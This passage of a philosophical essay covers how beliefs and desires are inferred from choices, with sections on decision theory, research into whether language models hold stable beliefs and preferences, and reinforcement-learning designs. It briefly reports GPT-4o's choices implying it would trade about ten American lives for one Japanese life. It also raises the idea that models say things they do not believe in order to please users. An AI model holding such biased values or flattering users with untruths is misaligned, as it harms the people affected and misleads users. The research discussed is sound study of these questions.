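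But the theorem's answer is unique only when we restrict utilities to those that don't depend on the state of the world. Suppose someone offers Ruth a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if a die shows one or two. She thinks the probability of rain is a quarter, so she chooses the die, which gives her a one in three chance. An observer who assumes that £10 is worth the same to her in any weather correctly concludes that she thinks rain is less than a third likely. Helen also chooses the die, and the observer wrongly concludes the same about her. She gives rain a probability of 0.4, but she values money only half as much on wet days. If £10 on a dry day is worth 1 to her, the bet on rain is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The die bet can win in either weather, so it is worth a third of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, or about 0.27.

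The assumption is usually reasonable for money, but less so for a glass of lemonade, which is better on a hot day than on a cold one. The standard fix is to treat "lemonade in hot weather" as a separate outcome. But Savage's theory also requires the agent to have preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states, including an act that gives her "lemonade in hot weather" when it is cold. Including the weather in outcomes also makes utilities like Helen's possible again.

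### The Jeffrey–Bolker rotation

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory that doesn't need such impossible acts. It asks an agent only to rank propositions, including propositions about what she herself will do, by how much she would welcome learning that they were true. The value of a proposition *X* is an average over the different ways *x* in which it could be true:

V(*X*) = Σ P(*x* | *X*) × V(*x*)

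where P(*x* | *X*) is the probability of *x* given *X*.

In this theory, every value depends partly on beliefs. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains this with Savage's example of a refreshing swim with friends. How good the swim would be depends on the chance of getting cramp, and how bad the cramp would be depends on the chance of drowning. The theory assumes that one can always divide a proposition further in this way, so no proposition is a final outcome whose value is independent of probability.

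The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that if an agent's ranking of propositions meets certain conditions, some pair of probabilities and values represents it, and that many other pairs usually represent it equally well. A graph helps explain why. Each proposition *X* is a point whose horizontal coordinate is its probability, P(*X*), and whose vertical coordinate is P(*X*) × V(*X*), where V(*X*) is its value. The line from the origin to this point has a slope of V(*X*), so the agent prefers propositions whose lines have higher slopes. If two propositions cannot both be true, adding their coordinates gives the point for "one or the other".

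Now rotate the whole graph slightly around the origin. All the slopes change, but their order stays the same as long as no point reaches the vertical axis, where its probability would be zero. The new coordinates therefore give different probabilities and values for exactly the same preferences. This is the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation. If we measure values from the agent's overall expectation, so that a proposition certain to be true has a value of 0, a clockwise rotation amounts to

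P′(*X*) = P(*X*) × (1 + *c*V(*X*))

V′(*X*) = V(*X*) / (1 + *c*V(*X*))

after resetting the scales, where *c* is the tangent of the angle. Welcome propositions become more probable and unwelcome ones less so, while the values change to compensate.

To apply this to Ruth, we have to assign probabilities to her own actions. Say she is equally likely to take the umbrella or leave it, whatever the weather. Her overall expectation is then 6.25, which we subtract from each of her scores. With *c* = 0.08, a rotation of less than five degrees, the numbers change as follows.

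| | P before | V before | P after | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, rain | 0.125 | 1.75 | 0.1425 | 1.54 |
| Umbrella, dry | 0.375 | −0.25 | 0.3675 | −0.26 |
| No umbrella, rain | 0.125 | −6.25 | 0.0625 | −12.5 |
| No umbrella, dry | 0.375 | 1.75 | 0.4275 | 1.54 |

Getting soaked is now half as likely and twice as bad. Taking the umbrella still ranks higher than leaving it, at about 0.245 against −0.255. But Ruth's beliefs are now rather strange, as if taking the umbrella were a sign of rain. She used to give rain a probability of 25% whether or not she took the umbrella. After the rotation, she gives rain about 28% if she takes it and 13% if she doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two probability functions that fit the same preferences can even differ on which of two propositions is more likely.

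Jeffrey's ranking does distinguish Ruth from Helen. Ruth would rather learn that it is raining and she has her umbrella, which she scores at 8, than that it is dry and she has it, which she scores at 6. Helen has the opposite preference, scoring them at 4 and 6. Their choices don't show this difference because neither of them can choose the weather. A full ranking of propositions contains more information than choices do, but it still doesn't determine *c*.

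Agents who can imagine things getting better without limit and also worse without limit are an exception. For them, any rotation would give some proposition a negative probability, so *c* has to be 0. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, thinks there are compelling reasons for an agent never to have such preferences. If he is right, this exception never applies to a rational agent.

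### Agents that make mistakes

Ruth and Helen maximise expected utility, but real people forget things, plan badly and hold false beliefs, so an observer also has to work out which of their actions were mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much harder this makes the problem. It describes an agent as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skills, biases and errors.

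Even if an observer knows exactly what an agent would do in every situation, any reward function is consistent with that behaviour. This is because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour. For example, a man who walks to work in the rain without an umbrella may want to get wet, or he may want to stay dry but plan badly.

This matters in practice for a machine that tries to help someone by working out what they want. Whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the resulting loss at least half the largest possible loss.

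One way to choose between explanations of an agent's behaviour is to prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. By this measure, no correct pair of planner and reward function can be much simpler than a bare description of what the agent does, because running the planner on the reward function produces that behaviour.

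But some absurd explanations come very close to this minimum. One is that the agent wants nothing and behaves as it does anyway. Another is that it is perfectly rational and wants, at every moment, to do exactly what it is doing. A third is that it is perfectly irrational and always does what it wants least. A programmer could write any of these by adding a few lines to a description of the behaviour.

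An observer who picks the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour can't even tell whether the person is pursuing something or avoiding it. If the correct explanation is written as a program, one can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs back before it starts. The new program produces the same behaviour and is hardly any longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the correct explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias precisely. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of people's planning would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture. The length of a program also depends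 on the programming language, and in a language designed for the purpose, the correct explanation could be a single character. But even if the conjecture is false, the reversal of signs is enough to prevent simplicity from picking out the correct explanation in any reasonable language. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes no real difference, since a program that models an agent that wants nothing can run as fast as one that simply produces the behaviour.

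People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. For instance, an observer who assumes that people usually choose what they think is better can reject the explanation that someone wants the opposite of what they seem to want and consistently chooses what they think is worse.

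### What can break the tie

An observer who knows the payoffs can infer beliefs from choices. Given Ruth's scores, taking the umbrella is worth 6 + 2*p* and going without it is worth 8 − 8*p*, where *p* is the probability of rain. If she takes the umbrella, her *p* is therefore at least 0.2, and offering her other payoffs would narrow the range. Researchers who study language models can state the payoffs in the prompt, but they must then assume that the model values the outcomes as stated.

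Observers can also ask about more gambles. Broome explains that other theories determine probabilities more tightly than Jeffrey's because they use preferences over arbitrary gambles, such as one that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. A coin toss can't affect the weather, so the agent has to imagine a world with different causes and effects.

Joyce prefers to ask about beliefs directly. He adds a ranking of how confident the agent is in each proposition to the ranking of what she would welcome. Both rankings have to satisfy certain axioms. For example, if she is more confident in *X* than in *Y*, she must also be more confident in "*X* or *Z*" than in "*Y* or *Z*" whenever *Z* is incompatible with both. The two rankings also have to fit together. Joyce shows that exactly one probability function then represents her beliefs, and that only the scale for her values is arbitrary.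 *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* proves a similar result.

In Ruth's case, one comparison is enough to show that *c* must be 0. She considers being out in the rain with an umbrella exactly as likely as being out in it without one, and any rotation would make these two probabilities unequal.

Economists who trust only choices may regard this as cheating. Joyce replies that there was never good reason to expect preferences to determine beliefs. A Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think some events unlikely. That seems right, but an observer still needs a way to obtain the confidence ranking. The natural method is to ask the agent, but answering is also behaviour, so the observer has to assume the answers are sincere.

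The remaining option is to look inside the system. Suppose engineers build one robot with separate files for Ruth's probabilities and utilities, and a second with separate files for Helen's. The robots behave identically, so watching them would not show which was which, but each keeps its beliefs separate from its desires. Ambiguity in attribution therefore does not show that the mechanism mixes the two, although some critics of the orthogonality thesis count it in their favour that a difference in probabilities can be offset by a difference in utilities. An engineer with access to the files could tell the robots apart by setting the probability of rain to 0.25 in both. Ruth's robot would still take its umbrella, but Helen's would leave it at home, because its expected utility would be 5.5 with the umbrella and 6 without it.

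Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob could beat her only with a very unlikely hand, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls. Her call fits two explanations. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, one could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when those chances were above or below one half.

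Even with access to the code, a reader has to check that a variable named "probability of winning" really holds an estimate of that probability. A trained network's activations have no such names, so a researcher first has to find out what they represent.

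## Do language models act as if they had stable beliefs and preferences?

Some philosophers accept interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its actions, assuming it acts rationally. On this view, there is no need to look inside the system. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply interpretationism to a language model that ran a character in a simulated town. The character visited every other resident, invited each one to a Valentine's Day party, and asked what they would like to do there. Little besides the goal of holding a party connects these conversations, so an interpretationist concludes that the character wanted to hold one.

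The philosopher Daniel Dennett, a leading interpretationist, held that beliefs and desires have to explain a system's behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. He was replying to the objection that interpretationism is too generous, since we could also describe a thermometer as having beliefs and desires. A thermometer doesn't meet his condition, because we can explain its behaviour just as well without them.

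For an interpretationist, beliefs and desires also depend on each other. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined each in terms of the other: people tend to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true. An interpreter therefore has to attribute both at once, and more than one pair may fit the same behavior, as with Ruth and Helen. With a language model, researchers can avoid part of this problem by giving the model its desires.

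### One number for each case

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this with nine models. They used 500 cases from each of three domains, and each case depended on one yes-or-no fact: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or whether people in a social science experiment had given higher answers on average in one condition than in another.

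Each model answered sixteen questions about each case. Three asked how likely the fact was, as a number, on a verbal scale, or by picking a range. One asked only for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve also asked for a decision but specified how to weigh the possible mistakes.

Smolin and Wilder expressed the same screening threshold in three ways. One prompt might say that the patient should be screened if the probability of disease is at least 20%. Another might say that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. A third might offer a bet that gains 4 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 point if not. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 4*p* is more than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 0.2, so all three prompts call for the same answer. Smolin and Wilder also used thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

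If a model has a belief about the patient, a single number *z* between 0 and 1 should account for all sixteen answers. A complicated enough rule could extract any set of answers from one number, so Smolin and Wilder allowed only simple rules. For each decision, they assumed that

ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)] = α + β × ln[*z*/(1 − *z*)]

where *q* is the probability that the model says yes. They fitted α and β separately for each question and required β to be positive, so that a higher *z* always makes a yes more likely. The model's threshold is the value of *z* at which it says yes half the time. With a threshold of 0.2 and a β of 3, for example, it would say yes about 8% of the time when *z* is 0.1 and 83% of the time when *z* is 0.3.

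Smolin and Wilder then tested their predictions on cases they had not used for fitting. They estimated *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, how often the predictions put two cases with different answers in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones did much worse. For the best models, just asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of using all the other answers.

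Smolin and Wilder fitted the rule on two domains and two kinds of prompt, then tested it on a third domain and a third kind of prompt. Its predictions for the most capable models were still accurate. Wording affected weaker models more. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent stated threshold, though one could call this risk aversion. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model shown.

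A model's belief about a case can still change between conversations. In a further experiment, two models wrote several separate passages of reasoning about the same case and then gave probabilities. About half of the variation in their answers depended on which passage came before. Smolin and Wilder could usually predict decisions made after one passage from answers given after another, but predictions from the same passage were generally better. (Whether such beliefs belong to the model, the conversation or a persona is a separate question.)

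### Beliefs combined with somebody else's payoffs

These results fit the belief half of the Humean picture well. Suppose a model gives a patient a 15% chance of kidney disease. It should recommend screening if the prompt sets the threshold at 10% and advise against it at 20%. Its estimate stays the same while the payoffs change, which is what the intervention test requires, at least as far as behaviour can show. If the model's estimate for a patient had changed with the payoffs, no single number could have predicted its decisions so well.

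These results show much less about what the models want. Someone who did not care about patients could follow the same instructions perfectly. Only the plain decision left the model to weigh the two mistakes for itself, and even then it may just have been repeating medical advice from its training text.

Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two numbers instead of one, and the predictions were almost exactly as good as before. The models could still have had desires of their own. A second number would have helped if something besides the probability, such as sympathy for the patient, had varied from case to case and affected the decisions. But a constant dislike of missing sick patients would lower the model's threshold in every case, so the fitted α would already include it.

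Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that *z* is a belief. That position is harder for an interpretationist to hold, because interpretationists think that predicting a system's actions well makes a belief attribution true.

### Asking models what they prefer

To study a model's own preferences, researchers can't set the payoffs themselves. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about pairs repeatedly and in both orders, and recorded how often a model chose each outcome.

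They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies a little from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ²*x* + σ²*y*)]

where Φ converts a distance along the standard bell curve into a probability. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome about 84% of the time. If the means are equal, it chooses each half the time.

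Utilities fitted in this way predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also more decisive and less likely to have cyclic preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano, and a piano to a parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three options formed such a cycle.

Some of the tests involved beliefs as well as preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked about uncertain events, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028, without stating any probabilities. The value that larger models gave such an event was closer to the probability-weighted average value of the ways it could happen. Larger models also tended to value a situation by what it was likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so the models' values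 seem to have depended on plausible causal connections. A Humean would expect this of things an agent wants only as a means.

Some of the preferences in the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny favouring any country when asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense", and that these systems went beyond repeating biases in the training text.

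But the fitted numbers may reflect the model's beliefs as well as its desires. The prompt presented each option as an observation and asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, so the answer could depend on what the model thought each observation implied. A model that valued all lives equally might still prefer one report of rescued people to another if it inferred from that report that more of the other people were safe.

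### Changing the question

Other researchers have found similar consistency in newer models. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) gave GPT-5.1 every pair from 144 teaching scenarios, ten times each, for a total of 102,960 comparisons. Its preferences were free of cycles 99.78% of the time, and the fitted utilities predicted the favoured option in 92.79% of pairs.

Like Mazeika and colleagues, Autenrieth asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always chose the option labeled A would appear indifferent. That is reasonable if the order only matters when the options are nearly equal in value. But in any one conversation the options come in only one order, and a good fit to the averages doesn't show which option the model would choose there.

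Language models' answers also vary with other changes that don't affect a question's meaning. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that models' answers to survey questions about values shifted greatly when researchers reversed the order of the answer scale or changed the response format. These shifts were often larger than the differences between human cultures that such surveys try to measure.

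Some effects of context are compatible with stable preferences, because people's choices depend on context too. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure instead of for practical use. People show an effect in the same direction. Calling a purchase a treat also changes what the buyer is looking for, whereas reversing an answer scale changes nothing relevant to the preference being measured.

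In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a harder test. They point out that philosophers often consider it easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and ask whether the preferences extend to new choices. For example, a model that prefers partial protection for a forest to a new museum should also prefer full protection to the museum. They took 100 outcomes, mostly in the form used by Mazeika and colleagues, and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, asking each question twenty times.

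A model passed a comparison if it chose each better version at least as often as any worse one. On average, models passed only 59.5% of the time. Scores ranged from 10.1%, for a model that had only been pretrained, to 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on. The models could identify the better versions, since they chose the better one about 97% of the time when they compared two directly.

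Larger models did not always do better. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Ajayi and colleagues warn that companies often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

The test is very strict, however, so a low score doesn't mean that a model's preferences are random. Seven different scores shuffled at random would be in rising order only once in 5,040 times. The pretrained model's scores failed the test nearly 90% of the time, but a rising curve fitted them as closely as it fitted almost any other model's scores, so many of the failures must have been small dips. The test is also too lenient in one way, because a model that ignored the changes and always gave the same answer would pass. Opus 4.6's average scores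 did stay notably flat. The results support a modest version of the claim in *Utility Engineering*: the models respond to what makes an outcome better, but not reliably enough for one ranking to predict all their choices.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when models estimated what other people wanted. The difference between what someone would pay for two items should equal the payment that would make her just willing to swap one for the other. The models' answers broke rules of this kind, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers. But models could make such mistakes about other people's desires while having consistent desires of their own.

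### Would a model work for what it prefers?

A model's consistent ranking might still affect nothing except its answers to questions about rankings. Mazeika and colleagues tested for a wider effect by asking open-ended questions, including which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the preferences carry over to freely written answers, but naming a painting has no consequences for the model.

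Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would do better work for outcomes they preferred. They first repeated the forced choices with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other language models judged the entries without seeing what was at stake.

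The judges preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice.

| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the resulting work |
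|---|---|
| Higher-ranked outcome instead of a lower-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to work hard | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause instead of no sponsor | 40.5% |

On Stalnaker's definition, this is a problem for the claim that the rankings reveal desires. If a model wanted an outcome and believed that good work would help bring it about, it should have done better work. The model might still have wanted the outcome but not believed that its work would help, since it may well have doubted that the sponsor existed. But then it is odd that the models did worse work for harmful causes. Perhaps they took the sponsor seriously only in those cases, or post-training had taught them to resist anything that looked harmful, whatever they believed about its consequences.

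A similar gap appears in economic games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much models cared about a partner's payoff and about the environment. Both estimates were higher when based on direct questions about the models' preferences than when based on their moves in strategic games.

### Plans, and goals that come from the user

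In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) look for desires in longer stretches of behaviour. To the objection that language models can hardly act because they only produce text, they reply that some models control robots, and that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. One early ChatGPT model offered more if it had previously played the other role, which suggests to them that it could take another player's position into account.

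Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and tools, provide stronger evidence. They can break a large task into parts, write code, run tests, and change the plan when something fails. They often write a list of steps and follow it. It seems natural to say that such an agent believes the error is in a certain file and wants the tests to pass, and this description helps predict which file it will open next.

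A sceptic can answer that the goal came from the user. Goldstein and Levinstein take this objection seriously, and they also acknowledge that many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. They cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that post-training produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, with no real deliberation about what to do. On this view, an agent's apparent goals are a patchwork left by its training and instructions.

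The source of a goal does not seem to settle by itself whether an agent desires it. An employee who wants to finish a report only because her manager asked for it still wants to finish it. But a Humean would add that the request matters to her only because she has some further desire, such as to keep her job or be helpful. The corresponding question for a coding agent is whether it has any lasting desire that would explain why it adopts the user's goals.

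Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is the most serious threat to the claim that language models have desires, because a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all this varied behaviour, and the model sometimes says things it does not believe in order to achieve that goal.

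In the forced-choice experiments, answers from many separate prompts formed a fairly consistent ranking, so something about the preferences must carry over from one conversation to the next, even if it has little influence on how hard a model works. This fits poorly with the idea that each conversation creates a new agent, whose beliefs and desires could still be distinct states but would not last beyond the conversation.

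The idea that models want to please the user risks explaining nothing, because almost any answer could be an attempt to please someone. To be useful, it has to rule out some behavior. It fits Zhou and Ackerman's finding that direct instructions improved the models' work while offers of preferred outcomes did not. It fits less well with the models' poorer work for harmful causes, since the user had asked for a winning entry in those cases too.

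Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that whether language models have beliefs and desires is still an open question. They expect the question to be easier to settle for philosophers who think a belief must be an internal state with the right role in producing behaviour. There is much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but researchers can examine everything that happens inside a model.

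## Which designs keep a world model and goals apart?

A system's design partly determines what researchers can find inside it. Some designs have one component that models how the world works and another that represents what to pursue. The clearest examples come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives numbers called rewards, and learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. A reward function is a plausible candidate for a desire if the agent itself stores it and uses it to choose between outcomes, but not if only the training program computes it.

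### Maps and stored values

A model-based agent learns a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function, which gives how much each result is worth. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* compares the transition model to knowing that a left turn leads to Cedar Street, and the reward function to knowing how desirable that would be. To choose an action, the agent works out where each option would probably lead and adds up the rewards along the way.

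A model-based reinforcement learning agent calculates expected utility using a learned transition model and a learned reward function, and it does well on tests of separability. An engineer can replace the reward function without changing the transition model, and an agent that finds a road blocked can update its transition model without changing its reward function. But the agent's goals affect which places it visits, so an agent that has only looked for food may know little about places without any.

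A model-free agent does without the transition model. A common type stores a single number for each action *a* in each state *s*, called Q(*s*, *a*), which estimates the total reward that will follow. After each step it adjusts this number:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. *α* sets the size of the adjustment, and *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

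A Q-value combines probabilities and rewards into a single number. An action with a Q-value of 0.2 might offer a 20% chance of a meal worth 1 or the certainty of a crumb worth 0.2, and the number does not show which. Similarly, the thermostat's signal for "ten degrees too cold" does not show the room's temperature or the target. If a neural network computes the Q-values, its inner layers may still hold more information about the world, but the design does not require them to.

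### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a design between these two. They describe each step by a list of features, φ, such as how much food and water the agent gets. A list of weights, *w*, gives the worth of each feature, so the reward for a step is φ·*w*. Since *w* stays the same from step to step, it can come out of the sum over future rewards:

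Q(*s*, *a*) = E[φ₁·*w* + *γ*φ₂·*w* + *γ*²φ₃·*w* + …] = ψ(*s*, *a*)·*w*

where ψ(*s*, *a*), the successor features, is the expected discounted total of each feature after the action.

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left has ψ = (0.9, 0.1), meaning 0.9 units of food and 0.1 of water, and going right has ψ = (0.2, 0.8). A hungry agent with *w* = (1, 0) values left at 0.9 and right at 0.2, so it goes left. If it becomes thirsty and *w* changes to (0, 1), the values become 0.1 and 0.8, and it goes right without further learning. An agent that had stored only 0.9 and 0.2 would keep going left, because it would have no record of how much water each direction provides.

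Rats can make a similar switch. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which rats learned to associate one lever with sugary juice and another with extremely unpleasant salt water. Researchers then put the rats into a state that mimicked salt deprivation, which they had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever. If they had stored only a single value for each lever, they would have kept avoiding the salt lever until they tasted the salt water again.

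Millidge and colleagues explain this with a model that learns a separate value for each kind of reward and weights each value by the animal's current need. The model factors value as ψ·*w* does, and it has no transition model. An agent's goals can therefore change independently of its predictions even if it has no general model of its world.

### How old goals affect the predictions

However, ψ depends on the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Suppose that going left leads to a second junction, with food one way and a spring the other. The agent learned ψ while hungry, when it always turned towards the food, so the 0.1 units of water predicted for going left are what it would get if it kept doing that. It could get a full unit by turning towards the spring. When it becomes thirsty, it still goes right for 0.8 units, whereas a planner with an accurate transition model would find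 the spring.

To fix this, Barreto and colleagues store successor features for several policies and rate each action by its highest value under any of them. If the agent had once learned to reach the spring, it would have a second entry for left, (0, 1). Left would then score 1, which is higher than right's score. Apart from errors in the estimates, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored one.

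It may still fall short of the best policy for the new goal. Ignoring estimation errors, Barreto and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

2/(1 − *γ*) × φ_max × *D*

where φ_max is the greatest length of φ, and *D* is the distance from the new *w* to the nearest *w* for which the agent has already learned a best policy. If *γ* is 0.9 and φ_max is 1, a new goal at a distance of 0.1 can cost at most 2 units of reward. Moving from (1, 0) to (0, 1) gives a bound of about 28. But in this case the total reward always lies between −10 and 10, so the bound guarantees nothing.

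In practice the method can do much better than its guarantee. Barreto and colleagues tested it in four simulated rooms, where the rewards for three classes of object changed every 20,000 steps. Its average reward was more than twice that of another method for reusing old policies, which had about twice the average reward of ordinary Q-learning.

The features also limit which goals the agent can adopt. If they count only food and water, no choice of *w* can make the agent seek shade. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning (2026)* criticises successor features for needing a list of features in advance. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem (2026)* notes that an agent can learn the features instead, but that the guarantees still assume the features can express every future reward. In the four-room experiment, some versions of the agent learned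 their features from the first 20 tasks, so the features they used to predict the future depended on earlier rewards.

### Moving the reward or blocking the path

Changes to the world cause a different problem. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) simulated two tasks based on Edward Tolman's maze experiments with rats. In the first, an agent explored a maze, then learned where a reward was by being placed beside it. In the second, the agent learned a path to a reward and was then placed next to a barrier that now blocked that path. Both tasks tested whether the agent would choose the right route the next time it set off from the start of the maze.

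An agent using the successor representation, an older version of successor features that predicts future visits to each location, found the new reward but walked towards the barrier. It had corrected only its predictions from the location beside the barrier, so its predictions from earlier locations still included places beyond the barrier.

| Design | What it stores | Reward in a new place | Barrier on the path |
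|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based planner | Next states and rewards | Finds the way at once | Takes the detour at once |
| Model-free learner | Total expected reward | Must learn again | Must learn again |
| Successor representation | Expected future visits and the worth of each place | Can find the way at once | Must learn again |

Russek and colleagues stress that these failures come from what each design stores and that no choice of settings removes them. In the successor representation, an engineer can cleanly change what the agent values, but a small change in the facts requires changes throughout the stored predictions. *Robust Successor Features (2026)* tries to fix this by giving transitions their own adjustable weights alongside those for rewards, though only for environments where transitions and rewards both depend linearly on fixed features.

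### Models that represent only what affects reward

Even a planner's transition model need not be a neutral description of the world. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents (2026)* points out, a world model only has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. An agent can estimate the value of a state by adding the expected immediate reward to the discounted value of the states that may come next:

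T*v*(*s*) = E[*r*(*s*, *a*) + *γv*(*s*′)]

where *v* is its current estimate of how good each state is, and the expectation is over the actions its policy might choose and their results. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if this calculation gives the same answers in both.

Suppose a door leads to a red room half the time and to a blue room otherwise, and both rooms are worth 5 to an agent. A false model in which the door always leads to the red room still gives the correct expected value of 5. If the agent's goals change so that the red room is worth 8 and the blue room 2, the correct value is still 5, but the false model gives 8, so its error is no longer harmless.

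Grimm and colleagues prove that each additional policy or value function can only narrow the set of acceptable models. With enough of them, only the true model remains. An agent with one narrow goal can therefore plan perfectly with a badly distorted model, but an agent that must evaluate many goals needs a more accurate model.

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, puts this idea into practice. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three connected networks. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third predicts good moves and the eventual result. MuZero uses these networks to search through possible futures. It matched its predecessor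 AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although only AlphaZero was given the rules.

Training adjusts all three networks together to improve predictions of the reward, the value and the choice of move. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)* notes that the transition model has no training target of its own. The hidden state doesn't have to match the real state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen. If the colour of the background never affects the score, MuZero doesn't need to represent it. An engineer who later wanted the program to pursue blue backgrounds could replace its reward predictor, but the hidden state might not contain the background's colour.

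*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero's learned model on pole balancing, lunar landing and the Atari game Breakout. The model predicted rewards less accurately for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. MuZero normally searches mainly among moves that its policy already favours. Without this guidance, planning with the learned model still worked to some extent for pole balancing but failed completely in the other two environments. The model was mostly useful for behaviour close to what the agent had already learned under its reward.

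Gaps in such a model can have causes other than reward filtering out irrelevant detail. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a network to redraw the game from MuZero's hidden states in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. The pictures were accurate for recent Go positions, but the ball was sometimes missing in Breakout. The ball matters a great deal to the score, so their suggestion that complex images are harder to learn explains the gap better than filtering does. They also trained the redrawing network together with MuZero, so these hidden states may have held more detail than usual.

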